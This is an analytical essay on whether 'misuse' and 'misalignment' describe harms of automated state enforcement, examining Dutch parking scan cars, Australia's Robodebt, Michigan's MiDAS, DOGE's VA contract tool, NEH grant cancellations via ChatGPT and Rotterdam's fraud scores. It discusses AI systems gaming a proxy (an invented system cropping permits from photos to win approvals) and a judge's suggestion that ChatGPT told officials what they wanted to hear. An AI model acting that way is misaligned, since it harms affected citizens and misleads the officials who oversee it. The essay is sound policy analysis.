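# Whether "misuse" and "misalignment" cover the harms of AI in state enforcement

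## What misuse and misalignment mean, and how to test them on a state

Writers often sort the dangers of artificial intelligence into two kinds. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause, as when a criminal has a chatbot write scam messages or a hacker has an AI system attack a power station. Misalignment is harm caused by a system acting against what people intended, as when a program told to trade profitably turns to fraud. This division has critics, and rival classifications have three or four parts, but it still shapes current work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might bring down civilisation, separates the two because misuse needs no divergence between a system and its user, since the system is helping with the user's own harmful aim.

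States use AI, and much simpler automated systems, to police, tax, detain and cut off benefits. State enforcement, meaning the use of public power to compel or penalise, can do harm even when an authorised official gives the instruction and the software works as instructed. People can lose money, their homes or their liberty. Whether such harm counts as misuse, misalignment or neither depends on how those terms are defined, and the definitions vary more than the shared vocabulary suggests.

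### Google DeepMind's four areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind means to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it names four areas of risk. In misuse, "the user intentionally instructs the AI system to take actions that cause harm", and does so "against the intent of the developer". In misalignment, the system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". A mistake is a short sequence of outputs that causes harm the system did not know about and the developer did not want. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might not know that a line needs maintenance, overload it and burn it out. Structural risks arise from interactions between many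 people, organisations or systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented the harm.

The definition of misuse requires that the harm go against the developer's intent, which assumes a developer who is separate from the user and would object. If a company builds a tool for a police force, knows what the force will do with it, and approves, the resulting harm falls outside the definition, even if it is deliberate and grave.

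Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a broad sense that does not require a scheming machine. They call a system misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is any factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must lie in the system or its training. The model need not be able to state the reason, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. A badly chosen reward in training qualifies, as does the bias of a lending system that turns down minority applicants because some part of the model rates them lower. By contrast, if a chatbot tells a joke about death to someone at a funeral without having been told about the funeral, they class the result as a mistake because the reason lies outside the system.

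The DeepMind definition of misalignment is broader than it looks. It could cover a welfare office's fraud score even if nobody claims the software has a plan. It doesn't cover harm that happens because the system lacked information, or harm done for reasons the developer would endorse.

The paper says that its scheme "is not a categorization", that the areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and that many real cases will mix them. It separates the areas by the defences they need, since stopping a bad human actor takes different measures from stopping a bad AI. Two of the four areas are out of scope. The paper excludes mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, already makes severe harm from error unlikely. It excludes structural risks because each tends to need its own treatment, often new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot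 supply.

The paper is about harms large enough to significantly damage humanity. A wrongful fine or even an unlawful deportation is far smaller, so it would be unfair to fault the paper for leaving them out. But according to the paper, the four areas also apply to harms from AI in general, so it is reasonable to test them on a city council's use of AI. Problems arise when someone keeps only the two areas DeepMind chose to work on and forgets the two it set aside.

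### Broader readings, and the question of whose intent

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey from the French Center for AI Safety, leaves the developer's intent out of both definitions. It defines misuse as people intentionally deploying AI to cause harm, and its list of such people ranges from malicious individuals to corporations and nation states. It defines misalignment as a system pursuing outcomes that conflict with human values, "irrespective of developer intentions". A government that builds its own system and uses it against its own population therefore commits misuse under the survey's definition, but not under DeepMind's.

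The survey's examples fit this definition less well than expected. Its misuse chapter covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and attacks on AI systems. The survey puts state surveillance and the automated handling of regulatory decisions under systemic risks, which it describes as threats that no single actor intended. But someone surely intends a social credit system, which is the survey's own example of state control over citizens.

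OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines misuse differently again, as people applying AI in ways that "violate laws and democratic values", and its examples include censorship and surveillance. A government, unlike a private fraudster, can often change the law. If it does, the test depends entirely on "democratic values", which the document doesn't define.

Whether a system is misaligned depends on whose intentions count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for governments by more than a hundred independent experts, defines misalignment as a propensity to act in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. It adds that these humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Choosing among them settles most cases about states before anyone looks at the facts. A deportation system that does exactly what the ministry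 wants is aligned with its user but may be badly misaligned with the community it targets. If society is the standard, every unjust act of enforcement by software is misalignment, and the word no longer distinguishes a faulty system from a bad order.

Misuse and misalignment are worth keeping apart because misuse can depend on alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call a system aligned in a narrow technical sense if it tries to do what its designers or users want. They argue that deliberate misuse of a very powerful system depends on this kind of alignment, because an operator cannot carry out a plan with a system that will not follow it. They write about future AI, but allow that the same tension between alignment and preventing misuse may exist, less severely, in today's systems. A ministry that intends harm is better served by software that follows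 its instructions.

Each word therefore has two usable readings, one narrow and one broad. Misuse in the narrow sense is deliberate harm that the developer did not want, while the broad sense covers any deliberate harm, whether or not the developer wanted it. Misalignment in the narrow sense means that the system knowingly departs from what people intended, in DeepMind's generous sense of "knowingly". The broad sense covers any departure from what people intended, including one that comes from ignorance.

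### From the developer to the person who pays

Real enforcement involves more parties than a developer and a user. A developer builds the system, and an operator, usually a public agency, deploys it and gives it instructions. An official acts on the system's output, and the affected person is fined, arrested or sent a letter ending a benefit.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), a study by the Dutch data protection authority, describes such a chain for the camera cars that look for unpaid parking in at least forty Dutch municipalities. Outside suppliers develop and maintain the software that reads number plates, and a parking contractor often runs the rest on the city's behalf. An employee, in many cities at a desk far from the street, looks at photographs and presses a button, and the motorist learns of the fine by post. Six of the nine municipalities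 whose arrangements the study lists had contracted out every stage, including objections. Legally, each fine is still the municipality's decision, but the authority found that cities lose part of their control over important safeguards when they contract out the work. "The user" could therefore be the city, the contractor or the employee, and the one who knows about the errors may not be the one who gave the order.

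The EU's AI Act calls the first links of this chain the provider, roughly the developer, and the deployer, roughly the operator. Both definitions expressly include public authorities, according to a summary by Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, so a state can be both at once. Under Article 3 of the Act, the provider sets a system's "intended purpose", and use outside that purpose is "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if it may result from foreseeable human behaviour. Misuse in this legal sense does not require bad intent. A harmful use that the provider wrote into the instructions is not misuse, though the Act may forbid it on other grounds.

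A state differs from the hacker in the textbook example in several ways. It makes the law that would otherwise prohibit its use of AI. It has authorised access under a contract, so it does not need to steal anything. DeepMind's defences against misuse include restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, but government departments tend to pass vetting. A state can also compel people, so those it uses AI on cannot opt out.

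States can compel developers too. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment research could serve censors, points out that governments can dictate by law what model companies align their systems to, and that an authoritarian regime could demand state-approved viewpoints. The developer's intent, which was meant to be a check on the user, would then be partly the state's own. Where the state is its own developer, there is no separate developer whose intent could check it.

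The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that states regulate AI in the market but do much less to account for it in their own exercise of power. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of North Carolina, found that the one remedy enacted there deals with a harm that has an intentional offender and a named victim. It also notes that an agency can comply fully with its internal rules without the people it decides about ever learning that AI was involved. Similarly, most Dutch parking fines gave motorists too little information about the role of the scan car. One state and one kind of fine prove little about the rest of the world, but a law written to deal with a culprit will be hard to apply when a harm has no culprit.

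### Four questions

The differences between the definitions come down to four questions that one can put to any case.

1. Intent: did whoever gave the instruction intend the harm or knowingly accept it?
2. Permission: did the use go against the developer's wishes or the operator's legal authority?
3. Departure: did the system depart from what its instructor meant?
4. Remedy: would blocking access or correcting the system's aims have prevented the harm?

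The intent question includes knowing acceptance because administrators seldom want wrong decisions for their own sake. More often, they learn that a certain share of decisions are wrong and carry on. Harm is plainly "deliberate" when someone intends it, but people dispute whether knowing acceptance also makes it deliberate. It is better to mark such cases as disputed than to settle them by definition.

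Permission can mean the developer's consent or legality, and a use may have one without the other. A company's terms may forbid what a statute allows, and a company may willingly sell what a court later finds unlawful. Of these, DeepMind's definition mentions only the developer's wishes, so a use can break the law and still not be misuse on the narrow reading.

Departure is the hardest to judge. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) separates what people say they intend from what they desire and what they value, and notes that even a clearly expressed intention may be faulty. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that designers' intentions may be bad or may not cover the case in hand. For example, there may be no answer to whether designers meant a robot to react in a certain way to an asteroid impact. Administrative orders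 have many such gaps. Shah and colleagues treat misalignment as a property of the model that can be assessed by examining the model alone. But that examination won't reveal what a council meant by an instruction or what it failed to consider. If the developer and the operator want different things, departure must be judged separately for each.

The remedy question is based on DeepMind's own reason for separating the categories. If neither standard defence would have helped, the label is no guide to a remedy, even where its definition fits. Removing a system trivially prevents any harm it does, so "blocking access" has to mean keeping out someone who shouldn't have access while legitimate work continues.

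In a clear misuse, someone intended the harm, the developer did not want it, the system did what its instructor meant, and denying that person access would have prevented it. On the broad reading, intending the harm is enough, even if the developer approved of the use or a statute allowed it. In a clear misalignment, nobody in the chain intended the harm, the system departed from what its instructor meant, and correcting its aims would have helped. The narrow reading also requires that the reason for the departure lie in the system or its training and be one the developer would reject.

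On either reading, a case is neither misuse nor misalignment if nobody intended the harm and the system did what its instructor meant. Making society the standard would count such a case as misalignment, but with the drawback already described. Only the narrow readings also exclude deliberate harm that the developer consented to and departures from what the instructor meant that result from missing information. A case can also be both misuse and misalignment, if someone gives a malicious instruction and the system goes further than instructed.

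### A fine for parking

An invented city buys a parking system. A car with cameras scans number plates, and software looks up each plate in a register of payments and permits. If it finds neither, it drafts a fine, which an employee approves on a screen. The council has ordered a fine for every parked car without a parking right. A man stops to lift his mother's wheelchair out of the boot. Her disabled permit is behind the windscreen, but the register does not link it to the plate, and a week later the fine arrives.

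Nobody intended the wrong fine, at least in the first week. The company sold the system for issuing fines and the council has the power to issue them, so the use is authorised even though this fine is wrong. The system followed the council's words. If the councillors assumed that permit holders were exempt, it departed from what they meant, and the case is misalignment on the broad reading. If they never thought about permits, there may be no fact about what they meant. On DeepMind's wording the case looks like a mistake, because the missing link is in the register and not in the software. That would be less certain if the permit showed clearly in the photograph and the software had learned to ignore it. A better register or an inspector on the pavement would have helped, whereas there is no intruder to lock out and a plate reader has no aims worth correcting.

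Real scan cars have the defect in the made-up wheelchair example. DutchNews.nl's *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026) reports that the Dutch cars cannot detect why a car has stopped, so people get fined while loading, and that disabled permits are not automatically linked to number plates. The plate readers are accurate, but the data protection authority says cities often mistake that accuracy for the accuracy of their fines.

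The authority illustrates the gap with an example. On the averages its surveyed cities reported, 1,000 scans produce 11 fines, 2 objections and 1 successful objection. The example assumes that one further fine is wrong but the motorist pays it. The false positive rate, the share of innocent cars that the process flags, is then about 0.2 per cent. That sounds excellent, but over 370 million scans a year it means some 750,000 wrong fines. The authority puts the share of fines that are wrong at 15 per cent, though two in eleven is nearer 18. The uncontested wrong fine is an assumption, but the authority did find that about a tenth of all fines are cancelled after an objection. It could not establish whether scan cars produce more wrong fines than inspectors on foot did, because the cities' data were incomplete.

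Errors that go on like this for years fit badly even in DeepMind's wider scheme, which also includes mistakes and structural risks. The scheme defines a mistake as a short sequence of outputs, and these errors last much longer. A structural risk leaves plenty of time for correction, but no single party could have prevented it by acting differently, whereas a city could prevent these errors by linking its permits to number plates.

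Small changes to the invented city can change how the case is classified. A clerk could use the cameras to follow a former partner's car. The company could switch to a system that learns from which fines employees approve, and that system could start cropping the dashboard out of photographs because employees then approve more fines. The council could learn that one fine in seven is wrong and continue anyway because refunds cost less than inspectors. Or the city could write its own software and send the cars mostly to a district that voted against the mayor.

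| Version | Intent | Permission | Departure | Remedy | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair | No | Authorised use | Unclear | Neither | Neither | Misalignment, if the council meant to exempt permits |
| Clerk | Yes | Against developer and city | No | Block the clerk's access | Misuse | Misuse |
| Cropped photographs | No | Authorised use | Yes | Correct the aims | Misalignment | Misalignment |
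| Known error rate | Accepted | Authorised use | No | Neither | Neither | Misuse, if acceptance is enough |
| Hostile district | Yes | Developer is the city; probably unlawful | No | Neither | Neither | Misuse |

People made the two categories for cases like the clerk and the cropped photographs, and both readings classify these easily. The hostile district is the most troubling case. The harm is as deliberate as the clerk's and reaches far more people, yet on the narrow reading it is not misuse, because the only developer who could object is the city that gave the order. On the broad reading it is misuse, but the usual defence against misuse is to keep the wrong people away from the system, which doesn't work here because the city owns it.

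## Instructions carried out to the letter

The invented city's parking system followed the council's wording even where it made no sense. Literal instruction-following means carrying out an instruction exactly as worded, whether or not the result is lawful, sensible or what the instruction's author meant. It can do harm in two different situations.

In one situation, a person's instruction differs from what they meant. King Midas wanted something harmless, but he asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his dinner turned to gold. Many people who write about AI treat this wish-granting problem as a standard picture of misalignment. In the other situation, the person means exactly what they say, but the order is unlawful. Perfect understanding of the person would not help there, because it would only make the system produce the unlawful result more reliably.

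Telling the two apart requires evidence of what officials intended, which governments seldom publish. Inquiries, courts and journalists have uncovered some of it for a few cases in Australia and the United States.

### How Robodebt made debts

Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients reported as they went along. The tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year.

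Jonathan Beach, the Federal Court judge who approved compensation for the scheme's victims, explains how it worked in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The scheme took a person's income figure from the tax office, divided it evenly among the fortnights in a period, and treated each share as the person's income for that fortnight. It then compared each share with what the person had reported. If the figures suggested an overpayment, the person had to explain the difference. Anyone who didn't supply enough information owed the government a stated sum, which it could take out of later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

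Suppose a man earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses his job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings. He correctly reports that he is earning nothing. His income for the year is A$20,800, which divided by 26 comes to A$800 a fortnight. On paper he now has A$800 of undeclared income in every fortnight he spent on benefit. Assume, to keep the sums simple, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. The calculation then runs:

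- Supposed overpayment per fortnight: (A$800 − A$150) × 0.50 = A$325
- Supposed debt for the year: A$325 × 13 = A$4,225

He owes nothing. A woman who earned A$800 in all 26 fortnights, claimed benefit in 13 of them and reported no earnings would also have a yearly income of A$20,800, but she would have been overpaid A$4,225. No calculation that starts from the yearly total can tell them apart, because that requires their fortnightly pay records.

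Averaging is accurate for someone with a steady wage. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher, said that the process assumed stable earnings throughout the year for many people who did not have them. The scheme was least accurate for people who had taken part-time and casual work, as the law encouraged them to do. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Australia had amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take such work.

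The result also depended on the period over which pay was averaged. According to a passage of the official inquiry's report, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, this was often whatever employment period the employer had indicated. The example assumes that the man's employer recorded the whole year. If the employer had recorded the date he left, his pay would have been averaged over the 13 fortnights he worked, and there would have been no debt.

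Asking people to explain a discrepancy moved the burden of proof, though the request would be reasonable in the woman's case. A creditor normally has to show that someone owes it money. Here, recipients had to show that they did not, and the scheme treated those who said nothing as owing the money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which the government set up in 2022, notes that the scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11. Some people would have needed payslips from a job they had left years before.

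Beach says the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The average claim was roughly A$4,070, close to the invented man's. These figures count debts that had no proper legal basis. Some of the 433,000 people may still have owed something, but the government had not done the work needed to show it. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected to Robodebt claims, and the settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of such a death.

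### What Australian officials knew

A false debt doesn't by itself show whether anyone intended it, so it matters what legal advice the departments had. The Law Society Journal gives the sequence of events. The Department of Human Services, which would run the scheme, set out its main features in a June 2014 minute that mentioned no legal obstacle. The Department of Social Services asked for its own legal advice, and in November 2014 learned that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that Human Services, which was developing the proposal, received this advice at the time.

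Investigators found that this involved intentional deception, not just poor communication. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, it found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officers of Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints against government, in 2017. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because the admissible evidence could not establish an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

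Those findings concern two people and particular events. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) goes further, and its preface describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It also notes how little interest anyone had shown in whether the scheme was legal. Beach says the unlawfulness was certainly clear by 2017, if not in March 2015, and the scheme ran for another two and a half years. By then an administrative tribunal had repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. But Beach was approving a settlement, not ruling after a trial. The claimants added an allegation of misfeasance in public office, broadly the deliberate or reckless abuse of official power, so that the settlement could cover it, and no court tested that allegation against witnesses.

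The first settlement, in 2021, was for about A$112 million. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants (AAP, 2026). AAP puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what the scheme collected.

The software averaged incomes because officials had told it to, and nothing in their instruction was lost when it was programmed. This doesn't look much like the Midas story. If ministers thought they were approving something else, the misunderstanding was between people and happened before anyone switched the system on.

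### Ninety-three per cent in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, went further than Robodebt by accusing people of fraud, not just of owing money. It flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, and when the state reviewed some of them, it found that the system had been wrong 93 per cent of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) specifies that this rate applies to cases the computer system had decided.

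If the 93 per cent rate held for every flag, nearly 50,000 of the accusations would have been false. The review covered only some of the cases, and the rest may have been better or worse, but no plausible correction would make the rate acceptable. Fraud also requires intent, which a mismatch between two records can't show by itself, since people misread forms and employers report late.

Here the result does seem to differ from what officials intended. A state that wants to catch fraud gains nothing from a list of mostly innocent people, unless it cares only about the money. But the error rate isn't enough to identify the cause. MiDAS may have correctly applied a bad rule, which would be literal instruction-following, or failed to apply a good one, which would be an ordinary software fault. Either would count as misalignment on the broad reading, but only the first would be the same kind of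 failure as Robodebt.

### "Munchable" contracts

A language model can read an instruction in context, which might help it avoid the Midas problem. American officials gave such models instructions in 2025. A presidential order that February gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had created in the White House, sent staff into the agencies to help.

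One of them was Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government. ProPublica reported that he joined the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, on 17 March and wrote a tool to review contracts the next day. The model's written instructions (its prompt) were to label a contract "munchable", meaning fit to cancel, unless it directly supported patient care.

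ProPublica obtained the prompts and showed them to specialists in AI and government purchasing. The tool gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, and the prompt left several important terms undefined. The model flagged internet service for VA offices because it was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care", which is true, although a hospital can't do without it. It flagged another contract while describing the service as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing". It also marked for cancellation a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. It had found no details of that contract and classified the work as administrative.

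Some of the errors came from misreading rather than from following instructions too closely. The model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Clearer instructions about patient care would not have prevented this.

Lavingia told ProPublica that the aim was never to cut contracts whose loss would make the VA less efficient. By that account, the internet contract is a clear wish-granting failure. But the prompt's history complicates that account. ProPublica found that every clarification made in response to past errors dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia guessed that a colleague had complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. If the people directing the work wanted a long list and did not much care what was on it, the model largely did what they wanted.

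The damage is hard to measure. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen that the VA later cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. The VA says its staff reviewed contracts several times before any cancellation. Nobody outside the department can say how many of the two dozen it would have cancelled without the tool. The tool's author said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

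### "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

The same order led to a second case, this one with a court record. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship. In April 2025 two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, describes how they chose which grants to cancel.

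The administration had ordered agencies to end support for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff had already rated their grants for any connection to DEI. Fox took the grants that staff had marked as not applicable, gave ChatGPT the short description of each, and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and fit within 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified to not knowing how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

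The words "at all" made that question very broad. Most research in the humanities concerns some group of people, so most of it relates to DEI at least slightly. ChatGPT answered yes for a project on ancient writings attributed to Moses because it would give insight into Jewish thought, and for a plan to digitise old medical books with movable flaps because this would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts". It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments, though its explanation mentioned waste management and infrastructure codes and had nothing to do with diversity.

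Judge McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred what its users were hoping for and supplied it. That would be a familiar kind of misalignment, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. It could explain the plastics answer, which the wording of the question can't. But this is the judge's conjecture, and nobody seems to have tested it, for example by giving the model the same descriptions with a neutral question. The wording is enough to explain most of the other examples.

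It is also unclear whether better answers would have saved many grants. The cancellation lists held about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 awarded under the previous administration survived. An NEH official testified that the DOGE employees made clear they were targeting any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it concerned DEI. Before first meeting the agency's leaders, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot" and made a list headed "Craziest Grants". A more accurate model would probably have changed the stated reasons for the cancellations more than their number.

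The two men also had a chance to correct the errors. The NEH's acting chairman wrote to them that cancelling was unjustified where the stated reason showed no DEI component, but they rejected the recommendation. Under oath, Fox defended the classification of a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust as "inherently related to DEI". So ChatGPT's answers, though some were odd, gave these officials what they wanted.

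McMahon ruled that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants and that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. The judge answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and noted that DOGE had selected it, written the prompt and set the criterion.

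### The four questions applied

Cancelling a grant or contract is a milder use of state power than pursuing someone for a debt, but the same questions apply. The table splits Robodebt at 2017, by which time Beach thinks it was certainly clear that the scheme was unlawful.

| Case | Intent | Permission | Departure | Remedy | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt to 2016 | Disputed | Unlawful | No | Neither | Neither | Neither, unless officials already accepted the harm |
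| Robodebt from 2017 | Accepted | Unlawful | No | Neither | Neither | Misuse, if acceptance is enough |
| MiDAS | Not shown | Authorised use | Probably | Correct the rules, if they were at fault | Unclear | Misalignment |
| VA contracts | Not shown | Authorised use | Yes, on the programmer's account | Correct the aims, in part | Arguable | Misalignment |
| NEH grants | Yes | Unlawful; developer's wishes unknown | Mostly no | Neither | Misuse only if OpenAI objected | Misuse |

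"Accepted" is a judgment about the Australian government as an institution. Many of the staff who sent notices in 2018 may never have heard of the tribunal decisions. An official could also know that averaging was unlawful and still believe that most of the debts were real. Whether that official accepted the harm depends on whether the harm is the false debt or the unlawful demand, though the difference is small for the person who gets the notice.

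The VA contracts are the hardest to place on the narrow reading. DeepMind classes harm caused by missing information as a mistake, and the model lacked most of each contract and any knowledge of how the department works. The ceiling lifts fit that category, but the records and billing contract doesn't, because the model's output described that service as essential while recommending its cancellation. A system that has the relevant fact and still follows the letter of its instructions comes close to "knowingly" causing harm, in DeepMind's broad sense of the word. But its developer might not reject that behaviour, since a company selling a general-purpose model may well want it to apply the test the customer wrote.

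Whether the use of ChatGPT on the NEH grants counts as misuse depends on the definition. OpenAI's definition refers to violating laws, so it fits a use that a court has found unconstitutional. DeepMind's definition depends on what the developer wants, and the court ruled on what the government had done, regardless of what OpenAI might have wanted. Under either definition, the label makes little practical difference. Without ChatGPT, Fox would still have had the keyword list and the agency's own ratings. A court blocked the cancellations by suspending them in 2025 while the case continued.

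Robodebt has the same problem with remedies. No intruder was involved, so restricting access would not have helped. Changing the formula would have stopped the false debts, but officials had asked for that formula, so someone first had to persuade or compel them to accept a different one. The 2014 legal advice could have done this if anyone had acted on it.

### Arithmetic, and bad policy

Robodebt wasn't AI. It divided one number by another and compared the result with a third. A formula has no internal activity that researchers could probe for knowledge of harm, so Robodebt could not have been misaligned in the narrow sense, whatever harm it caused. It also didn't learn from past cases, unlike the statistical risk scores that some welfare offices use. Robodebt is therefore poor evidence about how AI systems act.

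The Australian case is better evidence about what officials do with a machine that carries out every order, and in that respect the VA's language model was similar. Both systems treated missing information as a reason to go ahead. In Australia, people who didn't answer a letter were given a debt, and at the VA, the model labelled contracts "munchable" when it had no information about them. The Australian formula could not have done anything else, whereas the language model could have reported that it had too little information, but nobody had built the tool to do so.

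A second objection is that these were ordinary policy failures that happened to involve computers. The official verdicts on Robodebt lend it some support. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quotes the inquiry's description of "a costly failure of public administration", and Beach calls the scheme a public administration fiasco. A clerk can also average incomes without a computer. Services Australia's own history of the scheme lists the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" as one version, and the name suggests that staff were still doing part of the work by hand.

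Automation reduced the work needed to accuse someone. When an official has to look into each discrepancy, an agency can pursue only as many people as it has staff to investigate. Robodebt cut down the investigating officials did and left it to the recipients. Something similar happened in Washington. DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants about three weeks after its first meeting at the agency, where the official who described DOGE's aims could recall only "a couple" of cancelled grants in roughly two decades. Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days, "unless you write some code", and added that even then it wasn't really possible. The deadline was a foolish policy decision, but nobody could have pretended to meet it without software.

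Even if the objection is right that Robodebt was only a policy failure, several hundred thousand people still received unlawful demands through an automated system that did what its instructors intended. For at least part of that time, it is doubtful whether anyone was misusing the system, even in the broad sense. It is reasonable to call this bad policy, but that is a third category, which the division into misuse and misalignment does not include.

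## Scores that measure the wrong thing

Robodebt applied one fixed rule to everyone. Many agencies also use risk scores, which rank people or places by how likely an investigation is to find something wrong. Nobody can write down in advance what a fraudster's file looks like, so officials give the software old cases and let it find the patterns. The resulting score is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the agency cares about, and it can go wrong even when every instruction was sensible.

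Scores that measure the wrong thing are the best argument for keeping "misuse" and "misalignment" as they are. If a city wants to find fraud and its software picks out poor people who speak little Dutch, the software seems to have the wrong objective, which is what many researchers mean by misalignment. Whether misalignment fully covers the harm depends on how the score went wrong and what officials did once they knew.

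### How a city builds a score

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked dozens of cities for the inner workings of their welfare fraud models, and only Rotterdam handed over everything needed to take one apart. The city had built its model with help from the consultancy Accenture. From 2017 to 2021 it used the model to choose which of its 30,000 or so welfare recipients to investigate. The process had six steps:

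1. Historical cases: the city collected the files of recipients it had already investigated.
2. Labels: each file was marked "yes fraud" or "no fraud", and "fraud" included unintentional breaches of the rules.
3. Features: the city supplied 315 facts about each person, from age, gender and language skills to caseworkers' comments on physical appearance.
4. Model: a program built 500 decision trees, each a branching series of up to nine questions about those facts. Each tree corrected for the errors of earlier ones, and together they gave a score between 0 and 1.
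5. Threshold: the city ranked all recipients by score and marked the top tenth for investigation.
6. Investigation: officials checked bank statements and proof of address, or visited people at home, where they reportedly looked through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

On average, the city investigated about 1,000 people a year this way. Some lost part or all of their benefits, or had to repay large sums, because of small errors.

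None of these steps records who committed fraud. The labels record what investigators found among the people they chose to investigate, and the model can learn only from those findings. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*, an article for Dutch local officials, says that using data on all recipients would have been more correct, but no city has such data, because nobody knows whether the people it never investigated broke the rules.

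In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 recipients each, and 20 people in each group are cheating. Officials investigate 100 people from the first group at random and find 2 cheats. They investigate 10 people from the second group, all after tip-offs, and find 5. The cheating rate in the files is 2 per cent for the first group and 50 per cent for the second, so a model trained on them would rate the second group as far more suspicious, although the true rate is 2 per cent in both. Officials will also find more cheating in a group they investigate more thoroughly, for example by searching homes rather than only reading bank statements.

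Counting honest mistakes as fraud distorts the score further. Someone who reads Dutch poorly is more likely to fill in a form wrongly, so poor Dutch will predict "fraud" even if it has nothing to do with dishonesty. *Gekleurde technologie* (Rekenkamer Rotterdam, 2021), a report by the city's court of audit, warned that a variable standing in for low literacy could bias the results, and found the safeguards insufficient.

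### Goodhart's law

A proxy can also stop working because people rely on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once authorities use them for control. This is Goodhart's law, and the usual short version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

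In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest scores also favors large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates are not the best players. The top tenth of a fraud ranking will likewise contain some people whose files merely look odd. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in a storm it was not designed for.

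The other two variants involve someone changing the situation. In causal Goodhart, the authority's own action breaks the link between measure and goal. For example, if a company builds enough windmills in a windy place, the windmills slow the wind the company was counting on. In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the measure for their own ends. In the standard story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. Targets set for staff can have a similar effect.

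In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the damage from optimising a flawed measure depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large. Pushing the measure further can become useless, which is the weak form of the law, or do harm, which is the strong form. Occasional enormous gaps make the strong form more likely.

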